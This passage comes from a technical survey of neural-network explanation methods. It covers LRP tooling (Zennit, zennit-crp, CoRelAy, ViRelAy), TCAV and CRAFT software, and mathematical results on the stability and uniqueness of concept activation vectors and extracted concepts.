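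AttnLRP also assigns relevance to units inside the network, which CRP needs. In the language model Phi-1.5, it identified a neuron associated with cold as important for completing "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When the researchers switched off this neuron and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons can affect the output, but the example was hand-picked, and amplifying the sweets neuron may have had this effect regardless of its original relevance.

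AttnLRP has since become a standard reference. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods, uses AttnLRP's attention rules because standard LRP rules often fail on vision transformers. But its treatment of transformers isn't settled. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP must also assign relevance to token positions, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that relevance can differ from the effect of removing an input.

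Other recent work tries to make LRP easier to apply to new architectures. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the graph of elementary operations that deep learning software records to compute gradients. It therefore needs rules for operations such as addition and multiplication, but not for each new type of layer.

*HiLRP* (2026) addresses vision transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to parts of the image. In its comparison of 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures, no earlier method was reliable across all families of vision transformers. Simple extensions of LRP sometimes produced no relevance or far too much. HiLRP was the only method that conserved relevance across these designs. This is a useful technical improvement, but conflicting explanations can all satisfy conservation, as the table of rules showed. The comparison also covers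 only ordinary heatmaps, so it doesn't establish that conditional heatmaps for single units are reliable in these models.

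## Zennit, zennit-crp and the other software

Relevance propagation needs a rule for every layer, so its results depend on how the software assigns the rules. Zennit assigns them for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library. The zennit-crp package extends Zennit with CRP's conditional heatmaps. CoRelAy and ViRelAy group and display the explanations of a whole dataset. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy.

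### How Zennit replaces the gradient

PyTorch networks consist of modules, such as a convolutional layer or a ReLU. PyTorch records every operation on the way forward so that it can compute gradients on the way back. It also accepts hooks, which are pieces of code that run whenever data passes through a module in either direction. Zennit uses them to swap the gradient for relevance:

1. Just before a module runs, Zennit inserts a step that returns its input unchanged and attaches a hook to this step.
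2. On the way back, another hook at the module's output stores the relevance that arrives from the later layers.
3. When the backward pass reaches the inserted step, its hook applies the layer's rule to the stored relevance and sends the result on in place of the gradient.

Zennit can attach hooks only to operations that are modules, so it can't attach one to a ReLU written as a plain function call in the model's code. According to its *Getting started* guide, Zennit therefore supports only models built strictly from modules, including the activation functions.

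An object called an attributor runs the passes. The simplest one does one forward and one backward pass. Another implements SmoothGrad, which averages the results for several noisy copies of the image. Users can combine it with LRP rules to get a smoothed LRP heatmap. The occlusion attributor uses no gradients, so rules don't affect it.

The user also chooses how much relevance to start with. The examples in the documentation give the class of interest a relevance of 1 and all others 0, so the values in the resulting heatmaps add up to about 1 instead of the logit. Several of the examples run an untrained network on random numbers, so anyone copying them needs to load trained weights.

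### Why the choice of composite matters

A composite assigns a rule to each layer according to its type, name or position. Zennit includes several, among them these three:

| Composite | Dense layers | Convolutional layers | First convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonGammaBox | ε-rule | γ-rule | Box rule |
| EpsilonPlus | ε-rule | z⁺-rule | z⁺-rule |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | ε-rule | z⁺-rule | Flat rule |

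In a dense layer, every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a unit's inputs, and the box rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. The user has to supply these two values, which depend on how the images were rescaled for the network.

Different composites can rank the same channels differently. Suppose channels A and B in a middle layer feed two units of the next convolutional layer. The first unit receives 3 from A and −1 from B, so its value is 2. The second receives 3 from B alone. The logit is their sum, 5, and each unit's relevance equals its value.

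| Composite | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
|---|---|---|
| EpsilonGammaBox, with γ = 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| EpsilonPlus | 2 | 3 |

Channel A ranks first with one composite and channel B with the other. Deleting channels wouldn't show which ranking is right here, because removing either one lowers the logit by 2.

EpsilonPlus and EpsilonPlusFlat use the z⁺-rule in nearly all convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this rule produced almost identical heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel. The introductory example for zennit-crp uses EpsilonPlusFlat, so a user who follows it should repeat the analysis with EpsilonGammaBox to see whether the conclusions hold. Zennit's example script also offers Guided Backpropagation as a composite, so changing one word on the command line can replace LRP with a method whose heatmaps barely changed when the model's weights were randomised.

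### Canonizers

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still get different LRP explanations. The usual cause is batch normalisation, a step that rescales and shifts each channel. Suppose a layer computes $z = 2x_1 + x_2$ and batch normalisation turns this into $y = 2z - 2$. If both inputs are 1, then $z = 3$ and $y = 4$. If a relevance of 4 passes through the batch normalisation unchanged, the inputs get 2.67 and 1.33. But the two steps together are the same as one layer,

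$$y = 4x_1 + 2x_2 - 2,$$

for which the basic rule gives the inputs 4 and 2 and assigns −2 to the constant. The constants differ from channel to channel, so this can also change how channels rank.

Canonizers remove the ambiguity by temporarily rewriting the model in a standard form. One merges each batch normalisation step into the neighbouring layer. Another, for ResNets, replaces the additions at the skip connections, which are not modules, with a module that can be assigned a rule. Anders and colleagues cite two studies in which canonizing a network measurably improved its heatmaps.

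Zennit has ready-made canonizers for VGG networks and ResNets, but other designs can be difficult. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, so a batch normalisation step may belong to several layers and can't be merged in the usual way. According to a 2022 report on GitHub, DenseNets did not work correctly in Zennit without suitable canonizers. Researchers have since proposed canonizers for DenseNet and EfficientNet.

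Zennit's *Writing Custom Canonizers* warns that if a canonizer changes the model's output, the heatmap explains the changed model. Users can check for this by comparing the logits before and after canonizing, with the model in evaluation mode so that batch normalisation uses its stored constants.

### An analysis with zennit-crp

The zennit-crp package adds three things to Zennit. Users can specify conditions, such as "channel 50 in this layer, for class 1", and get the matching conditional heatmap. They can get the relevance of every channel in any layer they ask for. They can also build a store of reference images for each channel. An analysis of one photograph with a VGG-16 goes through these steps:

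1. Load the trained network and a dataset, and prepare the images in the same way as for training.
2. Choose a composite and a canonizer.
3. List the convolutional and dense layers, and tell the software to treat each channel as a concept. Users can also define concepts in another way.
4. Run the whole dataset through the network once, forwards and backwards. For each channel, the software records which images give it the highest activation and which give it the highest relevance.
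5. Run the photograph with its class as the only condition. This returns the ordinary heatmap and the relevance of every unit in the listed layers.
6. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions in the last convolutional layer, and sort the channels by the totals.
7. Fetch the reference images for the top five channels, and name each channel if its images have something in common.
8. Run the photograph again for each of these channels, with the channel as an added condition, to see where in the picture its relevance comes from.

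Only step 4 runs the whole dataset through the network, but the dataset has to stay available because step 7 loads the reference images from it. According to the package's PyPI page, *zennit crp*, step 4 takes 30 minutes for a VGG-16 and the ImageNet test set on a Titan RTX, an older high-end graphics card. The stored relevances depend on the model and the composite, so changing either means repeating step 4. The ranking in step 6 works without step 4, but the user then gets only channel numbers, with no images to help interpret them.

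In a VGG-16, only dense layers lie between the last convolutional layer and the logits. All three composites in the table apply the ε-rule to these layers, so they produce the same ranking in step 6. The heatmaps in step 8 and the rankings of channels in earlier layers can differ, because both require propagating relevance back through convolutional layers.

A condition only affects the layers between it and the input image. If a user sets a condition on a middle layer and then reads the channel totals of a later layer, the totals are the same as in the ordinary class explanation. The introductory example does this, and a reader could easily mistake its ranking for a breakdown of the chosen channel. Getting that breakdown requires reading a layer before the conditioned one.

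Heatmaps of different channels also need a common colour scale. The code in Zennit's introduction scales each heatmap to its own largest value, which makes a channel with 1% of the relevance look as strong as one with 50%.

### CoRelAy and ViRelAy

If a model relies on a shortcut in only a few dozen images, a user checking predictions one at a time may never see any of those images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) compares the heatmaps of all images in a class to find small groups that stand out. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy shows the result in a web browser.

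CoRelAy links each heatmap to the most similar others and builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $A$ contains a 1 for each linked pair and $D$ has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heatmaps that form two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Real groups are rarely fully separate, so users look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

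CoRelAy then applies a clustering method such as k-means to the eigenvectors. It can also arrange the heatmaps on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items close together. It saves intermediate results, so users can try a different number of clusters without starting again.

ViRelAy displays this map next to the images and heatmaps. Anders and colleagues demonstrate it on an older type of classifier, a Fisher vector model trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The bird images formed one fairly uniform group, but the horse images had several small outlying clusters. The images in each of these clusters had a copyright notice at the bottom, which the heatmaps highlighted. Researchers had already found this shortcut in 2019, so the demonstration shows how the tools work but doesn't show that they would help a new user find an unknown fault.

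Anders and colleagues also tested the pipeline on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks to tell two classes apart after adding a grey 2-by-2-pixel box to the top left corner of half the images in one class. When they put the box on test images of the other class instead, the networks were less accurate than normally trained ones in every case, so they had learned the shortcut. The separation between SpRAy's clusters, which serves as a warning sign, rose considerably in only some of the ten pairings. Clearly separated clusters are a reason to look at the images, but their absence doesn't rule out a shortcut.

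The watermark and the grey box are also easy cases because they always appear in about the same place. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so a shortcut that appears in different places in different images may not form a cluster. Clustering the channel relevances from CRP, as PCX does, avoids this dependence on position. CoRelAy accepts any kind of data, but according to Ecosyste.ms' *virelay*, a copy of the project's description, ViRelAy handles only images and expects attributions in the same shape as the input. A user would therefore have to cluster the channel relevances in CoRelAy and show ordinary heatmaps beside them.

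### Code for TCAV, ACE and CRAFT

Kim and colleagues published their TCAV code for TensorFlow, the main alternative to PyTorch. The user sorts concept images and random images into folders and writes a short wrapper that gives the code access to the model's layers and gradients. The ACE code builds on the TCAV code. Both date from the era of TensorFlow 1, so they can take some work to run on a current system.

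Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, is the easier way to run TCAV on a recent model. For each concept and layer, it returns the usual TCAV score, which is the share of images with a positive sensitivity, and the average sensitivity. The average reflects the size of the sensitivities, which the TCAV score leaves out. Users have to set up the comparisons with random images and run the significance test themselves. Captum also saves CAVs to disk and reuses them, so users who replace a concept's images have to force Captum to retrain the CAV.

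Captum's image tutorial uses Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues. Using Integrated Gradients can be an advantage. In the earlier example, the zebra logit stopped rising once the amount of stripes reached 1, so a photograph with three units of stripes had a sensitivity of 0. The average gradient along the path from no stripes to three units is 1/3, so the photograph counts as positive.

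CRAFT is available from its developers as standalone code and as part of Xplique, a larger explanation library. Xplique is written mainly for TensorFlow but includes a PyTorch version of CRAFT. In both the standalone code and Xplique, the user splits the network at the chosen layer into a part that computes the activation and a part that turns it into logits. This is simple if the network runs its layers in sequence, but can require rewriting some code if connections skip past the chosen layer.

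### Maintenance, transformers and licences

According to PyPI, the current version of Zennit in 2026 was 1.0.0, released in 2025 after a quiet period. In early April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Zennit* listed 30 open issues and no changes to the repository since July 2024. The latest version of zennit-crp on 15 March 2026 was 0.6.0. According to its page, the package is stable but the interface may change. The documentation was still unfinished, and planned features included a display for concept composition graphs.

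ViRelAy was under active development around August 2025, but one person had opened all 45 issues and submitted all 30 code contributions in the previous year. It also had few users who might report errors, with 44 downloads in a month.

Zennit's support for transformers is limited. In May 2024, its GitHub issues page listed open requests for an attention module and for modules with several inputs, which attention layers need because they multiply activations together. Users who want the AttnLRP rules can use LXT, a separate package by that method's developers.

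Captum's LRP code contains both the ε-rule and a γ-rule, and lets users set a rule for each layer, although Anders and colleagues say in their comparison of Zennit with other libraries that it offers only the ε-rule. Captum has no canonizers, so Zennit remains the better choice for LRP on networks with batch normalisation.

Zennit is under the LGPL (version 3 or later), which allows use in closed software but requires anyone who distributes a modified Zennit to share the changes. ViRelAy is under the AGPL, which also requires this of anyone who runs a modified version as an online service. The licence for zennit-crp, BSD 3-Clause Clear, is permissive but explicitly grants no patent rights. Captum uses a BSD licence, Xplique the MIT licence and the TCAV code Apache 2.0, all of which allow commercial use.

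### Which tool for which task

| The user has | Tool | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A concept in mind and example images of it | TCAV in Captum | Dozens of images per concept, many batches of random images, and a separate run for each layer |
| A class, but no labelled concepts | CRAFT, from Xplique or its own code | Images that the network assigns to the class, a layer without negative activations, and someone to name up to 25 concepts |
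| One puzzling prediction | zennit-crp | A model built from PyTorch modules, a suitable canonizer, and one pass over a dataset for the reference images |
| A dataset that may contain shortcuts | Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy | A heatmap for every image, clustering for each class, and a person to inspect the small clusters |

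## Mathematical results on the stability and uniqueness of concepts

Repeating a concept analysis on the same network can give different results. In TCAV, each run draws new random images, so the CAV and the score both change somewhat. In CRAFT and other extraction methods, several different concept banks may also describe the same activations equally well. Mathematical analysis can show how large these effects are and which of them more data will reduce.

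### Why CAVs settle down but TCAV scores may not

Wenkmann and Garreau study what happens when the concept images stay the same and the number $N$ of random images grows. This matches practice, since labelled concept images are scarce and random ones are not. They prove that a CAV $v_N$ from logistic regression approaches a fixed limit $v_\infty$, and that its deviations from this limit follow a normal distribution when $N$ is large:

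$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The variance of the CAV, meaning the sum of the variances of its entries, falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Ten times as many random images therefore give a tenth of the variance. The proof requires mild conditions, for example that the activations of the random images surround the average concept image in every direction. In experiments with 10 to 300 random images, the variance fell at about this rate in several image classifiers and in models for text, tables, and images combined with text.

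An image's concept sensitivity is the dot product of a gradient and the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score behaves differently because it depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. In the four-image zebra example, tilting the CAV from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$ changes the sign for only image 2, but this lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50.

Suppose an image's sensitivity has an average of $\mu$ over many draws of the random images and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If it is normally distributed, the probability that it is positive in a given run is $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

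| Average sensitivity | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 58% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Sensitivities that average near zero change sign from run to run, and they tend to change together because all the images use the same CAV. If 10 of 100 images are borderline, the TCAV score has a standard deviation of 0.016 when their signs flip independently and 0.05 when they all flip together.

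Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance of the TCAV score does not necessarily fall to zero as the number of random images grows. In their ImageNet tests with striped, zigzagged and dotted textures, the variance fell at first and then levelled off. It levels off permanently only if some images have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero, which would be a coincidence in a finite set of photographs. If the sensitivities are only close to zero, the variance does eventually fall, but this can take far more than 300 random images.

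The $1/N$ rule also leaves out the concept images. For a CAV computed as the difference between two averages, the variance is

$$\frac{V_R}{N} + \frac{V_C}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of concept images, and $V_R$ and $V_C$ are the variances of the activations in the two groups. Suppose both are equal to $V$ and there are 50 concept images. With 50 random images the variance is $0.04V$, and with 500 it is $0.022V$, but no number of random images can bring it below $0.02V$. Reruns that keep the same concept images don't reveal this remaining part.

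### α-TCAV: soft votes instead of hard ones

Ordinary TCAV assigns each image a value of 1 or 0, depending on the sign of its sensitivity $S$. Schnoor and colleagues replace this with a value between 0 and 1, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, which is close to 0.5 when the sensitivity is close to zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharply the value changes with $S$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every value approaches 0.5, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the values approach those of ordinary TCAV.

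These are the soft votes in the zebra example with $\alpha = 1$:

| Zebra image | Sensitivity before the tilt | Sensitivity after | Soft vote before | Soft vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The average soft vote changes only from 0.61 to 0.60. Part of this stability comes from the low value of $\alpha$, which pulls all the votes towards 0.5. The choice of $\alpha = 1$ is also arbitrary, because multiplying all the logits by ten would also multiply the sensitivities by ten.

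Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation. If $z_i$ is the gradient for image $i$ and $\Sigma$ now stands for the covariance matrix of the CAV itself, this standard deviation is $\tau_i = \sqrt{z_i^\top \Sigma z_i}$. The score for a class with $m$ images is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

They recommend two values of $\kappa$ for different purposes:

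- With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the image's average sensitivity is positive, given the sensitivity observed and no prior expectation either way. For a single image this corresponds to $\alpha^\dagger = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$, where $N$ now counts concept and random images together.
- With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same average as the usual procedure of splitting the images into $s$ batches, training a CAV on each, and averaging the TCAV scores. The corresponding value for a single image is $\alpha^* = \sqrt{N/(s-1)}/\sigma$.

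If each entry of the CAV in the zebra example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first choice gives a score of 0.66 before the tilt and 0.61 after it. This change is larger than with $\alpha = 1$, but only about a fifth of the change in the ordinary score.

The probability in the first choice accounts only for the noise from sampling images. It can be close to 1 for a concept with a trivial effect if the CAV is precise enough.

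### One CAV or many?

The two groups disagree about how to use a limited number of images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of random images each. Averaging the scores of $s$ independent runs divides the variance of a single run's score by $s$. When they divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs, the averaged score became more stable as the number of runs rose.

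Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the data makes every CAV noisier. With $s$ batches, the expected vote changes from $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\,\mu/\sigma)$ to $\Phi(\sqrt{N/s}\,\mu/\sigma)$, which is closer to 0.5 unless the concept is exactly neutral. The table applies their formulas to one image, with $N = 400$ and $\sigma = 1$. Each cell gives the average score and, in brackets, its standard deviation over repeated analyses.

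| Method | Positive influence (μ = 0.1) | Neutral (μ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, hard vote | 0.98 (0.15) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Four CAVs, hard votes | 0.84 (0.18) | 0.50 (0.25) |
| One CAV, soft vote with α* | 0.84 (0.13) | 0.50 (0.20) |
| One CAV, soft vote with α† | 0.92 (0.13) | 0.50 (0.29) |

Splitting the images halves the standard deviation for the neutral concept. For the concept with a positive influence, it lowers the average and makes the score slightly less stable. The soft vote with $\alpha^*$ matches the average of the four CAVs with less variation for both concepts.

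Schnoor and colleagues prove that the same holds for the score of a whole class. The version with $\alpha^*$ equals the average of the split procedure over all possible splits with the same overall CAV, so it removes the noise from splitting. The proof assumes that the CAV follows a normal distribution with a known covariance matrix. Users must estimate this matrix, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

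The right-hand column shows that with $\alpha^\dagger$, the score of a neutral concept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Collecting more images doesn't change this, because $\alpha^\dagger$ grows with $N$. With $\alpha^*$, the standard deviation of 0.20 also doesn't fall as $N$ grows if the number of batches stays the same. Only a fixed $\alpha$ lets the score settle at 0.5.

The researchers also compared the methods on photographs of birds, using a ResNet-18, ten visual attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of each CAV. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable method and $\alpha^*$ the least. But the soft votes gave almost the same concept ranking as the methods they replace, so their main benefit is to better indicate how uncertain a borderline score is. Users who care only about which concepts rank highest have less to gain.

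A single CAV makes good use of scarce images, but it doesn't produce the set of scores used in TCAV's usual significance test, so the user still needs random CAVs for comparison.

### What the counterexamples determine

In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derive the average and covariance of CAVs computed by subtracting the average activation for counterexamples from the average for concept images. The average CAV is $\mu_C - \mu_R$, where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the true average activations for concept images and counterexamples. The counterexamples therefore affect the average CAV as much as the concept images do, although people usually choose counterexamples with much less care.

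Suppose a layer has two units, one with activation $a_1$ that responds to stripes and one with activation $a_2$ that responds to close-ups of fabric. The average activation $(a_1, a_2)$ is $(3, 2)$ for striped fabrics, $(0, 0)$ for landscapes and $(0, 2)$ for dotted fabrics. The CAV for stripes points along $(3, 2)$ if the counterexamples are landscapes, and along $(3, 0)$ if they are dotted fabrics. If the zebra logit is $a_1 - 2a_2$, a step along $(3, 2)$ lowers it and a step along $(3, 0)$ raises it. The TCAV score is therefore 0 with landscapes and 1 with dotted fabrics, even though the network and the images of striped fabrics are the same.

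Adding images doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the CAV a more precise estimate of the difference between the concept images and the counterexamples the user chose. Both scores in the example would be reproducible. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept, computed from different image collections, had low cosine similarity.

The 2025 paper by Schnoor and colleagues also demonstrates that someone can manipulate CAV results to obtain scores chosen in advance.

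### Classifier CAVs and pattern CAVs

A second problem is that, even with suitable counterexamples, the best direction for a classifier can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. This happened in the earlier example with a reading and a writing direction, where the concept added multiples of $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated disturbance added multiples of $(1, 1)$.

For two normally distributed groups with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the weights of the best linear classifier are proportional to

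$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu_R)$$

Suppose the difference between the averages is $(1, 0)$ and the disturbance is strong, so that

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier's normal then points along $(11, -10)$. If the logit is $a_1 + 3a_2$, adding one unit of the concept raises it by 1, but moving by $(11, -10)$ changes it by $11 - 30 = -19$. The TCAV score would therefore be 0, even though adding the concept raises the logit in every image.

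Pahde and colleagues proposed pattern CAVs to avoid this. A pattern CAV comes from predicting the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation as a classifier does. It points from the average activation of the counterexamples to the average activation of the concept images, which in the example is the correct direction, $(1, 0)$.

FastCAV, another recent method, takes the vector from the average of all images to the average concept image. This vector has the same direction as the pattern CAV but a different length, so the two always give the same TCAV score, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Wenkmann and Garreau, citing the paper that introduced FastCAV, report that computing the difference between averages is about 46 times as fast as logistic regression. In their own test on tabular data, it also gave the most stable CAVs for a given computing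 time.

Some classifiers come close to the same direction. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, which changes the inverse matrix in the formula to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$. With $\lambda = 100$, the CAV in the example points along $(111, -10)$, almost the direction of the concept. Schnoor and colleagues show more generally that ridge regression approaches the pattern CAV when the penalty is strong and the groups are of equal size. So two users who both report a "linear classifier" may have quite different CAVs if their penalties differ.

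It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the methods they compared gave very similar CAVs, so CAVs may rarely diverge as much as in the example. However, they had no known correct CAVs to compare with, and similar CAVs can share the same error.

Pattern CAVs also have a weakness, because the difference between the averages includes the disturbance if the concept images happen to contain more of it than the counterexamples. If they contain half a unit more, the pattern CAV becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, and a step of this size raises the logit by 3 instead of 1.

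In the tests on birds, some attributes were common in certain species and rare in others, so the difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it partly reflected the species. To reduce this problem, Schnoor and colleagues also computed the difference within each species and averaged the results. The two directions often gave considerably different scores. For some of the soft-vote methods, the error relative to the within-species average rose slightly with more images, because the CAV was approaching the direction that partly reflected species.

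### Layers

To explain why results differ between layers, Nicolson and colleagues ask whether CAVs from two layers can ever be equivalent. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a$ of an earlier layer into that of a later one. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if adding $v_1$ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding $v_2$ in the later one:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every } a$$

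They prove that $f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$ can hold for every $a$ only if $f$ is a linear function plus a part that repeats every time the input moves by $v_1$. Subtracting from $f$ a linear function that maps $v_1$ to $v_2$ leaves a remainder with the same value at $a$ and at $a + v_1$, so the remainder repeats with that period. Nothing in how a network is trained suggests that $f$ would have this form.

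Consistency fails for the single ReLU unit $f(a) = \max(0, a - 1)$. Adding 1 to an input of 0 leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output from 1 to 2, so no single $v_2$ describes both cases.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured the mismatch for stripes in a ResNet-50. The CAVs of neighbouring layers were closer to consistent than random vectors, but some mismatch remained even when they adjusted the second vector to minimise it. They suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept.

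This definition is strict because it requires exact agreement for every image, so two CAVs can fail it and still give similar TCAV scores. To measure how well the scores themselves agree across layers, the researchers compute $|2(p - 0.5)|$, where $p$ is the share of layers in which a concept scores above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the concept's influence and 0 if they split evenly. If three layers out of four are above the average, it is 0.5.

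The mean was 0.87 for their ImageNet model and 0.84 for Elements, their synthetic dataset. In Elements, 5.5% of class-concept combinations had a value of 0 and 23% had 0.5 or less, so disagreement was more frequent than in the ImageNet results given earlier. Computing CAVs in several layers, as they advise, reveals such contradictions but doesn't show which layer to trust. For rulers in the melanoma photographs, CAVs from two layers indicated opposite influences, although their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

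### Related concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to another concept. To study this, they trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes occurred in all combinations, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the version described earlier, where triangles were the only red shapes, their similarity was slightly positive. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the two CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

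CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarity. A CAV for "red" therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green". A positive score for red may mean only that blue would count against the class.

Because TCAV ignores the size of a sensitivity, even slight entanglement between concepts can produce the maximum score. Suppose a logit depends only on triangles, so that its gradient always points along the CAV for "triangle", and the CAV for "red" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the triangle CAV. Every image then has a positive sensitivity to red, at 30% of its sensitivity to triangles, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

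Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between all pairs of CAVs and checking whether the pattern makes sense. This catches entanglement only among the concepts the user has included, so a CAV for "horse" that partly represents meadows will look fine if there is no CAV for meadows.

### Position in the image

To see whether a CAV depends on position, Nicolson and colleagues reshape it into the layer's spatial grid and compute the length of the vector at each position. If a CAV has the entries $(3, 4)$ at the left position and $(0, 1)$ at the right, the lengths are 5 and 1, so the left position has much more influence on the concept sensitivity.

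The maps were even on average when the concept pictures showed objects in varied places, and concentrated on one side when the concept appeared on that side. Individual CAVs can favour different positions and still average out to an even map, so looking at single runs is useful too.

An uneven map can be correct. In the melanoma model, the CAV for dark corners had its largest values in the corners in early layers, as expected. The CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top, which suggested that the example pictures were biased. When the researchers retrained the CAVs on randomly flipped pictures, the CAVs became more accurate and more layers gave significant TCAV scores. But the map for dark borders remained almost as uneven, so the model itself may encode borders differently at the top.

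### Why NMF can have several solutions

CRAFT looks for non-negative tables $U$ and $W$ with $A \approx UW^\top$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$UW^\top = (UR)(R^{-1}W^\top)$$

so $UR$ and $R^{-1}W^\top$ reconstruct the activations exactly as well. They are an equally good solution if neither contains negative numbers. Some choices of $R$ only rename the concepts or change their units, which is harmless. Others change what the concepts are.

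The earlier pair of concept banks is an example. The vectors $(1, 0, 1)$ for stripes and $(0, 1, 0)$ for grass can be replaced with $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$. An image with $u_1$ units of stripes and $u_2$ of grass then has $u_1 - u_2$ units of the first new concept and $u_2$ of the second. The first amount must not be negative, so the replacement works only for images with at least as many units of stripes as of grass.

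A picture of grass alone rules out the new vectors, because writing its activation, $(0, 1, 0)$, in terms of them requires −1 unit of the first and 1 unit of the second. If the data also include a picture of stripes alone, the original two vectors are the only exact solution, apart from their order and length. Images that show one concept without the others therefore help narrow the possible solutions. This may be an advantage of CRAFT's crops, since a crop is more likely than a whole photograph to show only grass.

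However, allowing a third concept vector can break this uniqueness. The bank can then contain stripes, grass and their mixture, $(1, 1, 1)$, so the activation $(2, 1, 2)$ is either two units of stripes and one of grass, or one unit of stripes and one of the mixture. CRAFT uses 25 vectors, and nobody knows the right number in advance. Real reconstructions also leave a large error, so many concept banks may be nearly as good as the best one.

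A stable result doesn't prove that the solution is unique. If the software always starts from the same point, it will return the same concept bank every time, even if others fit equally well. Running it from different starting points is a better test, although several of them can still lead to the same solution when many exist.

### Overlap between human-chosen and extracted concepts

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares concepts extracted by sparse autoencoders with human-chosen concepts from a concept bottleneck model, which scores a list of labelled concepts and then predicts the class from these scores alone. Both methods learn a set of vectors and combine them with non-negative coefficients.

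All the activations that such combinations can produce form a cone:

$$\mathcal{C}_D = \{\alpha_1 d_1 + \dots + \alpha_c d_c : \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_c \ge 0\}$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_c$ are the concept vectors. If a human-chosen vector lies inside the cone of the extracted vectors, it is a combination of them. The method searches for the combination closest to each human-chosen vector, preferring combinations that use few vectors. The reported coverage is the share of the human-chosen vectors' squared length that these combinations reproduce.

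In the example with stripes and grass, $(2, 1, 2)$ lies inside the cone. The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ doesn't, and the nearest point in the cone is $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. That point has squared length 0.5 and $(1, 0, 0)$ has squared length 1, so the coverage is 0.5.

High coverage sounds like good evidence that a tool has found human concepts, but a test with untrained autoencoders showed otherwise. These are the results for a ResNet-50, on the bird photographs and on ImageNet:

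| Measure | Birds, trained | Birds, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Share of variance in the human-chosen concepts' scores that a linear model predicts | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on the 20 most active concepts in an image (F1 score) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The random autoencoders had much higher coverage because random vectors point in all directions. In a plane, for example, non-negative combinations of three vectors at 120 degrees to each other reach every point, so their coverage is always 1, whatever the vectors represent.

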